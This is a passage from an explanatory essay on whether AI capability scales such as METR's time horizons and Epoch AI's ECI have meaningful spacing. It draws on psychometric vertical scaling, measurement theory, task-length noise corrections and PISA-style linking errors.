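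The figures behind this table come from an earlier conference paper on the project, Briggs, Weeks and Wiley's *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning* (2008). Yearly growth is for pupils followed from grade 3 to grade 5. The last column compares the standard deviation in grade 7 in 2006 with that in grade 3 in 2003.

| Item slopes | Calibration | Ability estimate | Growth per year | Grade 7 spread relative to grade 3 |
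|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Separate | Bayesian | 0.29 | 79% |
| Equal | Separate | Maximum-likelihood | 0.28 | 68% |
| Equal | Hybrid | Bayesian | 0.29 | 83% |
| Equal | Hybrid | Maximum-likelihood | 0.27 | 69% |
| Varying | Separate | Bayesian | 0.45 | 108% |
| Varying | Separate | Maximum-likelihood | 0.42 | 94% |
| Varying | Hybrid | Bayesian | 0.38 | 116% |
| Varying | Hybrid | Maximum-likelihood | 0.35 | 100% |

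Some of the difference in yearly growth comes only from the units. In the last column, which doesn't depend on the unit, the change in spread ranges from a narrowing of almost a third to a widening of 16%. Briggs and Weeks concluded that there was little evidence of shrinkage. That conclusion fits the four scales with varying slopes much better than the four with equal slopes.

In every pair, the maximum-likelihood scale narrows more than the Bayesian one, probably because the grade 3 test had 48 questions and the later tests had about 84. The shorter test is less precise, which increases the spread of the maximum-likelihood estimates in grade 3 and reduces the spread of the Bayesian ones.

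Growth slowed on all eight scales. The average pupil gained between 0.31 and 0.51 standard deviations from grade 3 to grade 4, but only between 0.06 and 0.14 from grade 6 to grade 7.

The choice of scale also affected how many schools were rated above average. Briggs and colleagues estimated how much each school had added to its pupils' reading. In grade 4, 271 of 941 schools were reliably above average on one scale and 207 on another. The schools' rankings changed much less, with correlations between scales of about 0.79 or higher.

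### Growth in sixteen states

*A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) collected results from 16 states for the 2007–08 school year to see whether these patterns were common. It divided each gain by the standard deviation of the two grades involved, to compare states that used different units.

| Average gain, in standard deviations | Reading | Mathematics |
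|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Gains tended to shrink in higher grades in 15 of the 16 states in reading and in 14 in mathematics. Part of the sharp first drop in reading comes from Wyoming, where the average rose by 1.29 standard deviations from grade 3 to 4 and then fell by 0.20. Without Wyoming, the first two reading gains are 0.50 and 0.38.

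Shrinkage was much less consistent. In the states' published figures, the spread in grade 8 averaged about 90% of the grade 3 spread in reading and 100% in mathematics, but Florida's fell to about 60% in both subjects and Wisconsin's rose to 129% in reading. In Colorado, the spread on the official reading scale fell to 77% by grade 7, while the spread on the research scale that used the same three choices as the state rose to 108%. The two Colorado scales cover different years and may use different common items, but the gap between them is still a reason not to conclude much from one scale's spread.

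Deceleration looks at least partly real, since it appears under so many methods. The timing of tests also provides some evidence. Three states tested in the autumn, so their "grade 3 to 4" gain mostly reflects learning during grade 3, a year earlier than in the other states. In mathematics, that gain was about 0.74 standard deviations in the autumn states and 0.47 in the rest. This is what one would expect if younger children learn faster on these scales, but three states are a small sample.

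Some of the smoothness in the published trends came from manual adjustments. In two states, the average score in a higher grade was initially below the average in the grade beneath it. The states and their contractors then changed the upper-grade scores to follow a smooth curve. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such adjustments are allowed, a state could produce any growth pattern it wanted.

### A penalty that stretched METR's scale

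AI models have no counterpart to a grade-level population, so the question of whether such a population's spread shrinks hardly applies to AI scales. But estimation choices can still stretch or compress the ends of an AI scale, and METR's time horizons are a clear example.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind the mistaken penalty on steep curves that affected METR's fits until that March. Instead of maximizing the likelihood alone, the fit maximized

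10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β².

To correct the mistake, METR raised the 10 to 100,000, which leaves the second term, the penalty, with practically no effect.

The penalty applied to the slope and not to the horizon, so the fitted curve still had to match the model's average success rate. As a result, a curve made shallower by the penalty turns around a point somewhere in the middle of the tasks. The table shows three invented models whose slopes the penalty lowers from 0.70 to 0.65, with the turning point set at one hour for simplicity.

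| AI model | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon, slope 0.70 | 50% horizon, slope 0.65 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 8.3 minutes | 7.1 minutes | −14% |
| Middle | 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 |
| Strong | 80% | 7 hours 15 minutes | 8 hours 26 minutes | +16% |

The weak model's 50% point lies to the left of the turning point and the strong model's lies to the right, so a shallower curve moves both further away from it. The strong model's horizon goes from 53 times the weak model's to 71 times, so progress from one to the other looks about 8% larger when counted in doublings, which is the reverse of shrinkage.

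METR found the same pattern in its real data. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which is why recent models' horizons fell after the correction. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier models. In the invented example, it likewise lowers the weak model's 80% horizon by 26% and the middle model's by 14%, while the strong model's stays at one hour.

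### Noise in human task times

Errors in the recorded task lengths can stretch the top of the scale in much the same way. METR estimated these errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks that had both a researcher's estimate and human times. About 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error, and in METR's noise model the geometric mean of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases. But most of the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have only an estimated length, so there are no human times to average.

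Many of the longest recorded task lengths are overestimates, so random errors do not cancel out at the top of the scale. Suppose 40 tasks actually take four hours and 10 take 16. In each group, one estimate in ten is four times too long, one in ten is four times too short, and the rest are right. Twelve tasks then have a recorded length of 16 hours, but four of them actually take four hours.

Suppose an AI model solves every four-hour task and a quarter of the true 16-hour tasks. Among the twelve tasks recorded as 16 hours, it solves the four short ones and two of the eight long ones. This 50% success rate suggests a horizon of 16 hours, although the model fails three quarters of the tasks that really take that long.

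At the other end, some tasks recorded as short are actually long, and the model's failures on them pull down its 80% horizon. METR thinks that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

A crude remedy is to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so greatly overestimated lengths for long tasks can't be the only reason for their high results.

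METR also tried a correction called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR couldn't remove the errors from the recorded lengths, so it added more and measured the effect. It created 200 datasets at each level of extra noise, refitted the horizons and drew a trend through the results. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without any noise.

METR's correction for noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction divides the original horizon by the factor by which adding as much noise again would raise it. The corrected figure implies that this factor is about 1.57, so the added noise would raise the horizon from 12 hours to almost 19. With the public tasks left out, the reduction was 26%. METR concluded that noise could account for roughly 25% to 40% of this model's horizon under the standard fit.

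That range understates the uncertainty. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Reversing a 150% increase would cut the horizon by 60%, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. The method also extends a trend beyond the data.

The correction did bring different success curves closer together. Four of METR's curves had given estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 of between about 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours. After correction, the estimates ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The estimate from the curve with a common slope for all models changed by only 6%, probably because noise cannot flatten that curve for one model alone.

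Task-length noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it mainly stretches the recent end of the scale. A 36% reduction is about 0.65 doublings, or nearly three months of progress at the rate METR found on this suite for models since 2023. The problem could be at least as large on TH2, where most task lengths are estimates.

### The ends of the capability indices

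The penalty in the first Rosetta Stone fit, which Ho and colleagues set at a strength of 0.1, could also distort the ends of the scale. It shifts a model's capability estimate more when the model's scores constrain that estimate less. In a least-squares fit, a score of 50% constrains the estimate about 28 times as strongly as a score of 95% or 5% on a benchmark with the same slope. A weak penalty will therefore shift the estimate for a model with only these extreme scores about 28 times as far as the estimate for an equally capable model with scores near 50%.

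Models with extreme scores are most common at the two ends of the scale, so a penalty on capabilities would probably compress those ends. A penalty on slopes would stretch them, as it did in METR's fit. If the fitted slope of every benchmark is too shallow, the same differences in score imply larger differences in capability. The two effects could partly cancel out, and it is hard to tell from the formula alone which is stronger.

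The current ECI avoids the first effect, because Epoch AI's flat priors on capability don't pull models toward the middle. These priors can have a smaller effect in the other direction. When a strong model is close to the ceiling on most benchmarks, its scores rule out low capabilities much more firmly than high ones. For example, if the plausible values are 160 with a probability of 50%, 164 with 30% and 174 with 20%, Epoch reports the average, 164, although the most probable value is 160.

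The prior on slopes may matter more. Pulling slopes toward a typical value is easier to defend than pulling them toward zero, and METR also considered it reasonable. But the prior has the most influence on the newest and hardest benchmarks, because they have few middling scores. If a model's score on such a benchmark rises from 10% to 50%, the log-odds rise by 2.2. That is a gain of 22 ECI points if the slope is 0.1 per point, but only 11 if the slope is 0.2. Until more results arrive, the prior therefore stretches the top of the scale if new benchmarks are steeper than usual and compresses it if they are shallower.

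Fixing the two reference models at 130 and 150 removes any distortion that stretches or compresses the whole scale equally. If a fit shrank every distance by 10%, the ECI scores after rescaling would be exactly the same. Only uneven distortion remains, most likely above 150 and among the weakest models.

### Testing with simulated models

Researchers can measure such distortion by simulating AI models with known capabilities. They would space these models evenly along the scale, generate benchmark scores with realistic noise and delete scores wherever the real data has gaps. They would then fit the index as usual and compare the estimated distances with the true ones. If true steps of 0.2 units are estimated as 0.2 in the middle but 0.15 at the top, the fit compresses the top by a quarter. Repeating the simulation with a weaker penalty or different priors would show which choice is responsible.

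Ho and colleagues have already used simulated data, though to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise, it usually did so within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where progress had been steady. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Ho and colleagues could not have measured it with real data, because nobody knows the true capabilities of real models.

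Some of the simulated benchmarks should depart from the formula used in the fit. A useful test would make the newest benchmarks unusually steep, include faulty questions in some and let a few models specialize. For time horizons, a tester could start with known task lengths, add errors of the size METR found and check how far the estimated horizons differ from the true ones. METR has said it hopes to study task-length noise with simulations and with a Bayesian model that treats the true lengths as unknown.

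## Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Simulations can show how far a fit distorts the spacing between invented models, but the researcher must first decide what counts as an equal step. For real models, Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. But it also treats a change in the slope of a trend as progress speeding up or slowing down, which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal gains.

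### Order and spacing

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in first place may have beaten the second by a tenth of a second, and the second may have beaten the third by a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as one from 20 °C to 30 °C, although 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

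The zero and the unit of a capability scale are conventions. If the spacing is a convention too, the scale is only ordinal, meaning it can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every current measure of AI capability is only ordinal.

### The same scores from a different scale

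Suppose the best model's capability C rises by one unit a year, and a benchmark has a difficulty D of 2 and a slope of 1. Someone replaces every capability with E = exp(0.5C) and every difficulty with d = exp(0.5D).

| Year | C | E = exp(0.5C) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.72 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.48 | 73% |

The logistic formula, rewritten for the new scale, becomes

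expected score = E² / (E² + d²).

It gives the same scores as before for this benchmark and any other with a slope of 1. For other slopes, the exponent is twice the slope. No benchmark result can therefore support one scale over the other. But the yearly gains are 1, 1 and 1 on C and 0.65, 1.07 and 1.76 on E, so progress that is steady on C accelerates on E. A transformation that curves the other way would make the same progress slow down.

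The psychometrician Frederic Lord used this freedom on real tests. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), he found in all six of his data sets that harder items tended to have steeper slopes, and he removed the correlation by transforming the ability scale. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reproduces one of his transformations, a cubic formula that makes the step from an ability of 1 to 2 about three times as long as the step from −2 to −1. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer the original scale.

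AI benchmarks may show the same pattern. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Evening out the slopes as Lord did would stretch the upper part of the scale and make recent progress look even faster.

A different transformation of the scale would change how the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compares with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put the three models at 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61 when they included early data, so the second step was about 1.6 times as large as the first. The natural logarithms of these values are 0.01, 0.48 and 0.96, which makes the two steps almost equal. People who found GPT-5 the less impressive advance may have been spacing the models differently from the index, in which case neither need be wrong.

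### When test data could fix the spacing

Ballou rejects the conclusion that test data can only ever support a ranking. He bases his argument on additive conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory from the 1960s that uses steps in one quantity to measure steps in another.

Suppose question r is harder than question q, and four models have these chances of success:

| Model | Question q | Question r |
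|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | |
| L | | 50% |
| M | 80% | |
| N | | 80% |

L does as well on the harder question, r, as K does on the easier one, q, so the step in ability from K to L exactly offsets the step in difficulty from q to r. The step from M to N offsets it too, so in that sense the two steps in ability are equal. This reasoning requires knowing only which chances of success are equal, so it doesn't depend on a logistic curve.

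The claim can also turn out to be false. With another pair of questions, the step from K to L might offset a larger difference in difficulty than the step from M to N does, and then no single spacing would fit both comparisons. If all such comparisons agree and some technical conditions hold, only one spacing of the models lets ability and difficulty combine by addition, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The Rasch model, with its equal slopes, has this additive structure. The scale E does not preserve it, because steps that offset the same difference in difficulty are longer at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

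This is difficult to check on real answers because nobody observes the true chances of success. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a Bayesian method that allows for errors in the answers and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. In simulations from *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, such a check had little power with 250 test takers to detect departures from an interval scale, but it worked quite consistently with 1,000.

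Ho and colleagues had only 179 AI models. The Open LLM Leaderboard data, which includes answers to individual questions from 4,416 models, would be large enough by model count. But many of those models are closely related, so they provide less information than the same number of pupils would. A positive result would also apply only to the leaderboard's questions, not to long software projects.

Even an interval scale may not measure the property people want. Ballou imagines a factory that rotates its workers among its machines and records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist uses these records to space the workers so that steps between workers offset steps between machines. An engineer then times the work and finds that output is the share of the day the worker spends working multiplied by the share the machine runs. For three workers who work 25%, 50% and 100% of the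 time, the two steps are equal on the theorist's scale, which is the logarithm of the engineer's. On the engineer's scale, the upper step is twice as large as the lower. Both are interval scales, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which one matters to it.

On the theorist's kind of scale, with a slope of 1, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of ability on any question, from simple addition to research mathematics. Ballou points out that equal gains on this scale may not match other ideas of achievement, such as how long it takes to learn the material or how hard a teacher has to work.

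### Unequal slopes and whole benchmarks

The simple form of Ballou's argument requires the items to have the same order of difficulty for all test takers, which fails when slopes differ. An extension of the theory allows for different slopes by treating the slope as a multiplier. It builds the scale within a group of items that share a slope and requires the other groups to be consistent with that scale. A large bank of school questions could supply such groups, but the Rosetta Stone data have 38 benchmarks, each with its own fitted slope, so most groups would contain a single benchmark.

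Using whole benchmarks as items adds another problem. The shape of a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of questions, so its makers can affect the spacing between models without intending to. If half the questions have difficulty −3 and half +3, all with a slope of 1, models with capabilities of −1, 1 and 3 score about 45%, 55% and 75%. The models are evenly spaced, but converting these scores with a single logistic curve makes the upper step more than twice as large as the lower one.

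Fitting many benchmarks together averages out some of these distortions but can't remove them all, because the fit assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption. Psychometricians can avoid it with a method called Mokken scaling, but this only ranks the models.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the exact shape matters. They replaced the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, with a clipped line:

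expected score = α(C − D), limited to values between 0 and 1.

| | Sigmoid | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Size of the step from 70% to 90%, relative to the step from 50% to 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The two curves predict scores about equally well. The sigmoid does slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit. But the last row, derived from the two formulas, shows that the curves space models differently.

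Better data could sometimes settle the choice of curve. Lewis notes that chess ratings originally used a normal curve, but officials switched to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI, scores near 0% and 100% would help in choosing a curve, but guessing and faulty questions distort those scores the most.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. It can change the relative size of two small steps, such as those from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 and from o3 to o3-pro, but the overall pattern stays much the same. He worries more about the assumption that one curve shape fits every benchmark, because the tests changed along with the models.

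### Minutes are a ratio scale of human effort

A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable. Minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit, but they measure how long people work. Lewis illustrates this with the corrected horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

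METR's fit uses the logarithm of time, so every doubling of time counts as an equal step. The gap from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds support for logarithms in research on human response times, where in a common model the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for that person. A child may need a thousand times as long as a mathematics student to solve a problem, but few people would call the student a thousand times better at mathematics.

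That argument concerns people. Equal ratios of human time could still be unequal steps in difficulty for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here α is the AI model's ability, t is the task's length in human time, and f converts that time into difficulty for AI. The slope β and the function f are the same for all models. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

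The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.05 units per doubling of human time inside the flat stretch and by 0.3 units per doubling above it. A model would then need to gain about 0.2 units of ability to go from 2 to 30 minutes. The same gain from 30 minutes would take it only to about 47 minutes.

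To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both versions of their method were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line gave almost the same results.

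The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Tasks in that range still vary a lot in difficulty for AI, so some feature other than human time may predict their difficulty, or nothing may predict it well. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect a straight line beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. A new flat stretch among week-long tasks would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep stretch would slow their rise.

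They also compared METR's horizons with the abilities α from their own fit, using the zero and unit that fit best. The two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The abilities matched METR's horizons even more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of Rasch ability labelled in minutes. Its spacing comes largely from the logistic curve, as it does in the ECI.

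This also limits what a conversion into human time can achieve. *BRIDGE* states that tying item difficulties to completion times resolves the ambiguity of the scale. The conversion does supply a meaningful zero and unit, but equal steps in difficulty correspond to equal ratios of time only where difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time.

### Converting capability into minutes

Ho and colleagues related their capability scale to METR's horizons with the formula

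horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. The horizon doubles with each additional 0.19 units of capability, or roughly 4.5 ECI points. This is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index.

The formula turns a straight line on one chart into an exponential curve on the other, so the two charts can give opposite impressions of the same models. They also disagree about which model was halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5:

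| Halfway point measured in | Capability | Horizon | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | 2.13 | 26 minutes | o1-mini (high) |
| Minutes | 2.47 | 92 minutes | o4-mini (high) |

Ho and colleagues obtained the formula by fitting a line to a random 60% or so of the models with known horizons, and used the rest to check it. The resulting R² was 0.85, higher than for most single benchmarks. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

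A later comparison, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, found an even closer fit, with an R² above 0.99. A statistical consultant read capability scores off a chart that Anthropic had published and compared them with the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons. The fitted line predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, longer than METR could measure at the time.

### Whether agreement between the scales supports their spacing

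The close relation between capability and log horizon is weaker evidence for the spacing of both scales than it appears, because the scales are not independent. They cover many of the same models, both include software tasks, and both use a logistic curve to turn success rates into positions on a scale. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with a model's plain score on METR's suite, with each doubling of the horizon matching a gain of about 6 percentage points.

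A high R² is also weak evidence about spacing. For models spaced evenly from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's, the R² between C and exp(0.5C) is above 0.99, even though a step near GPT-5 is 1.7 times as large on the transformed scale as the same step near GPT-4. Lewis gives a cruder example, in which ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, which contain no information about spacing. An R² of 0.85 confirms that the two scales put models in a similar order, but it can't show that either has equal steps.

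The scales may even share a distortion. A smooth transformation can bend a straight trend gradually but can't put a sudden break in it, so the faster growth that both scales show from 2024 needs another explanation. Progress may really have sped up, but Lewis suggests instead that the kind of task being measured changes at about the same point on both scales. In the ECI, benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning became much more common just as reasoning models arrived. In METR's suite, models moved from single-step tasks to longer ones, where a small improvement on each step greatly improves performance on the whole task.

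Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may appear to have shallow slopes only because recent models score near their ceilings, and a fit with the right slopes would already correct for a real difference in steepness. Still, his argument weakens the case for treating the two scales as independent evidence. Agreement with a measure that shares neither the tests nor the logistic curve would be stronger evidence. Lewis thinks economic measures come closest, since money has its own unit, but he concedes that they are only loosely connected to what models can do.

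### What order alone can support

Several useful comparisons need no assumption about spacing:

- Rankings stay the same under any order-preserving transformation. They also seem fairly robust to the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared two success curves on problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles, one logistic in the logarithm of human time and the other an exponential decay in time itself. The two agreed closely on how models ranked.
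- A lag behind the frontier is a difference between dates. If a new model matches the best model of nine months ago, it is nine months behind on any scale. A lead is different. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity required extending a trend line, and that depends on the spacing.
- Speeds over the same stretch are comparable. If one developer went from 140 to 150 in six months and another took a year, the first was faster over that stretch, however large it really is. Comparing a rise from 130 to 140 with a rise from 140 to 150 does require equal steps.
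- Predicted success on named tasks doesn't change, because the curves change along with the scale.

Forecasts do depend on the choice of scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. In the example with yearly capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, continuing the line gives 4 in the next year. Adding the last yearly gain on the transformed scale, 1.76, gives 6.24, or 3.66 on the original scale. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1, the two forecasts imply scores of 50% and 42%. Forecasters can check these predictions a year later, so they have a practical reason to prefer the scale on which straight lines have best predicted later scores, even if nobody can show that its steps are equal gains in capability.

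## How uncertain the long-run trends are

Whichever scale a forecaster uses, a trend line carries the errors of the scores and links behind it. School testing has a standard way of adding these errors up. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, repeats some questions from one round to the next and uses them to link the rounds. The standard error of a change in a country's average is

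√(SE₁² + SE₂² + L²).

SE₁ and SE₂ are the sampling errors of the two averages, which arise because only some of the country's pupils take the test. L is the linking error (PISA calls it the "link error"), which comes from the choice of common questions. For comparisons between 2018 and 2022, the OECD put it at 2.24 points in mathematics, 1.47 in reading and 1.61 in science, on scales where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points.

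Suppose a country's mathematics average falls by 9 points and the sampling error is 3 points in each year. Without the link error, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points and the 95% margin is 8.3 points, so the fall looks statistically significant. Adding the link error raises the margin to 9.4 points, and the fall is no longer significant.

Testing more pupils reduces the sampling errors but not the link error. An average over dozens of countries might have a sampling error of only half a point, but the change in that average would still have an error of about 2.3 points. Using more common questions does reduce the link error. In the earlier example with three common questions, the differences were 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing by the square root of three gives a link error of 0.17. With 27 questions that varied as much, it would be 0.06.

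Linking errors build up along a chain. Four independent links with an error of 3 points each give a total error of √(4 × 3²), or 6 points. If all four errors went in the same direction, the total would be 12 points.

METR's series has two links between task suites, from TH1 to TH1.1 and from TH1.1 to TH2. The first link changed the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by about 0.6 doublings. If the second had an independent error of that size, the combined error would be about 0.85 doublings, or three months of progress at the recent pace. A joint fit such as the ECI has no chain of constants to add up, but the distance between old and new models still depends on the benchmarks between them.

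### What the error bars contain

The error bars on the main AI scales look alike on a chart, but they cover different kinds of error.

| Scale | How the bar is calculated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First Rosetta Stone fit | Change one model's capability until the fitting loss rises by 5% | Any stated probability; the choice of benchmarks |
| ECI since November 2026 | Take the 5th to 95th percentile of the plausible values | The choice of benchmarks; errors that related benchmarks share |
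| METR's time horizons | Redraw the tasks and attempts many times and take the middle 95% of the results | Errors in task lengths; the choice of curve; kinds of task missing from the suite |

The bars in the first fit, by Ho and colleagues, are a sensitivity test. They show how far a model's estimate can move before the loss rises by 5%, and there is no reason for that range to match a 90% or 95% interval. The bars also depend on data about other models. If the loss is a sum over all scores, doubling the dataset with results for unrelated models doubles the permitted rise and makes every bar about 41% wider, although the evidence about each original model is the same.

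The ECI's 90% credible intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These two models have no uncertainty of their own because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in every draw. The uncertainty about them is instead included in the intervals of all the other models, and it grows with distance from the two reference models.

Suppose that before rescaling, the two reference models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model halfway between them has an ECI of 140, with a 90% interval of about ±2. A model with a raw capability of 3 has an ECI of 170, with an interval of about ±4, even though its raw estimate is just as precise.

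Related benchmarks can make the ECI's intervals too narrow. The fit treats a model's errors on different benchmarks as independent, but a model that does better than expected on one coding test will often do so on another. If the errors on four equally informative benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 58% larger than if they were independent.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws about 80 task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, allowing repeats. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the horizon. Any one family is missing from about 37% of rounds, so the interval shows how much the estimate depends on which of the available families METR happened to include. The interval often runs from half the estimate to double it.

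The interval is wider and lopsided for a model near the top of the suite. Claude Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, so the upper end was five and a half times the estimate and the lower end was a little less than half of it. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and redrawing tasks from it can't add any, so almost nothing limits the upper end.

METR found that most reasonable changes to the analysis left recent horizons within these intervals. Noise in task lengths adds further error. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals grew by only 14%, because they were already so wide.

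METR's error bars and Epoch's also differ in width partly because they use different probability levels. For the same normally distributed error, a 95% interval is about 19% wider than a 90% interval.

### Growth rates and the choice of tests

Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to about 13 ECI points a year. Their separate rates for the periods before and after April 2024 correspond to about 8 and 16. ECI scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. This last rate uses only two models, and an error of 3 points in the newer model's score would change it by more than 2 points a year.

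Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, to find out how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Under their conversion into time horizons, those limits correspond to doubling times of about 5.2 and 3.5 months.

This range is about as wide as the interval around the trend line, 0.45 to 0.67, which comes from the scatter of the models. If the two sources of error were independent, combining them as PISA does would give roughly 0.40 to 0.70, which is wider than either published interval.

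METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 depend more on the choice of tests than its results for most other models do. Without the published tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. On four of the five machine learning research problems, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. On the fifth, Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time.

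These few tasks have a large effect on the apparent speed of progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. With all tasks, the horizon grew from 4.9 to 12 hours, a pace of one doubling every 58 days. With only the private tasks, the pace was one doubling every 136 days, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stayed the same. Over the much longer period from GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon, to Opus 4.6, using only the private tasks lowers the number of doublings only from 7.5 to 6.8.

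### Why trends are firmer than levels

An error that affects every model equally cancels out when two models are compared. PISA's link error behaves this way. If the common mathematics questions made the 2022 round look 2 points too hard, every country's change would be 2 points too high, but this would hardly affect the difference between Finland's change and Japan's.

On the ECI, new models' scores also share the errors in the reference models. In the example above, suppose a second new model is at 3.1 before rescaling, which gives it an ECI of 172. Each new model's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, whereas treating their errors as independent would give about 3.5. Calculating the correct figure requires both models' values from the same draws of the Bayesian fit, not just the two published intervals.

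METR's bootstrap redraws tasks separately for each model, so its intervals don't account for error that the models share. All the models took largely the same tasks, so a draw of unusually hard tasks would lower most of their time horizons together. Using the same redrawn tasks for every model would show how much of the error any two models share.

The trend line is fitted to the logarithm of the time horizons, so if every horizon is off by the same percentage, the line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. If every horizon were ten times too long, the line would be 3.3 doublings too high. A forecast of when models reach a given true horizon would then be about 23 months too early if horizons double every seven months, or 12 months too early if they double every 3.6 months.

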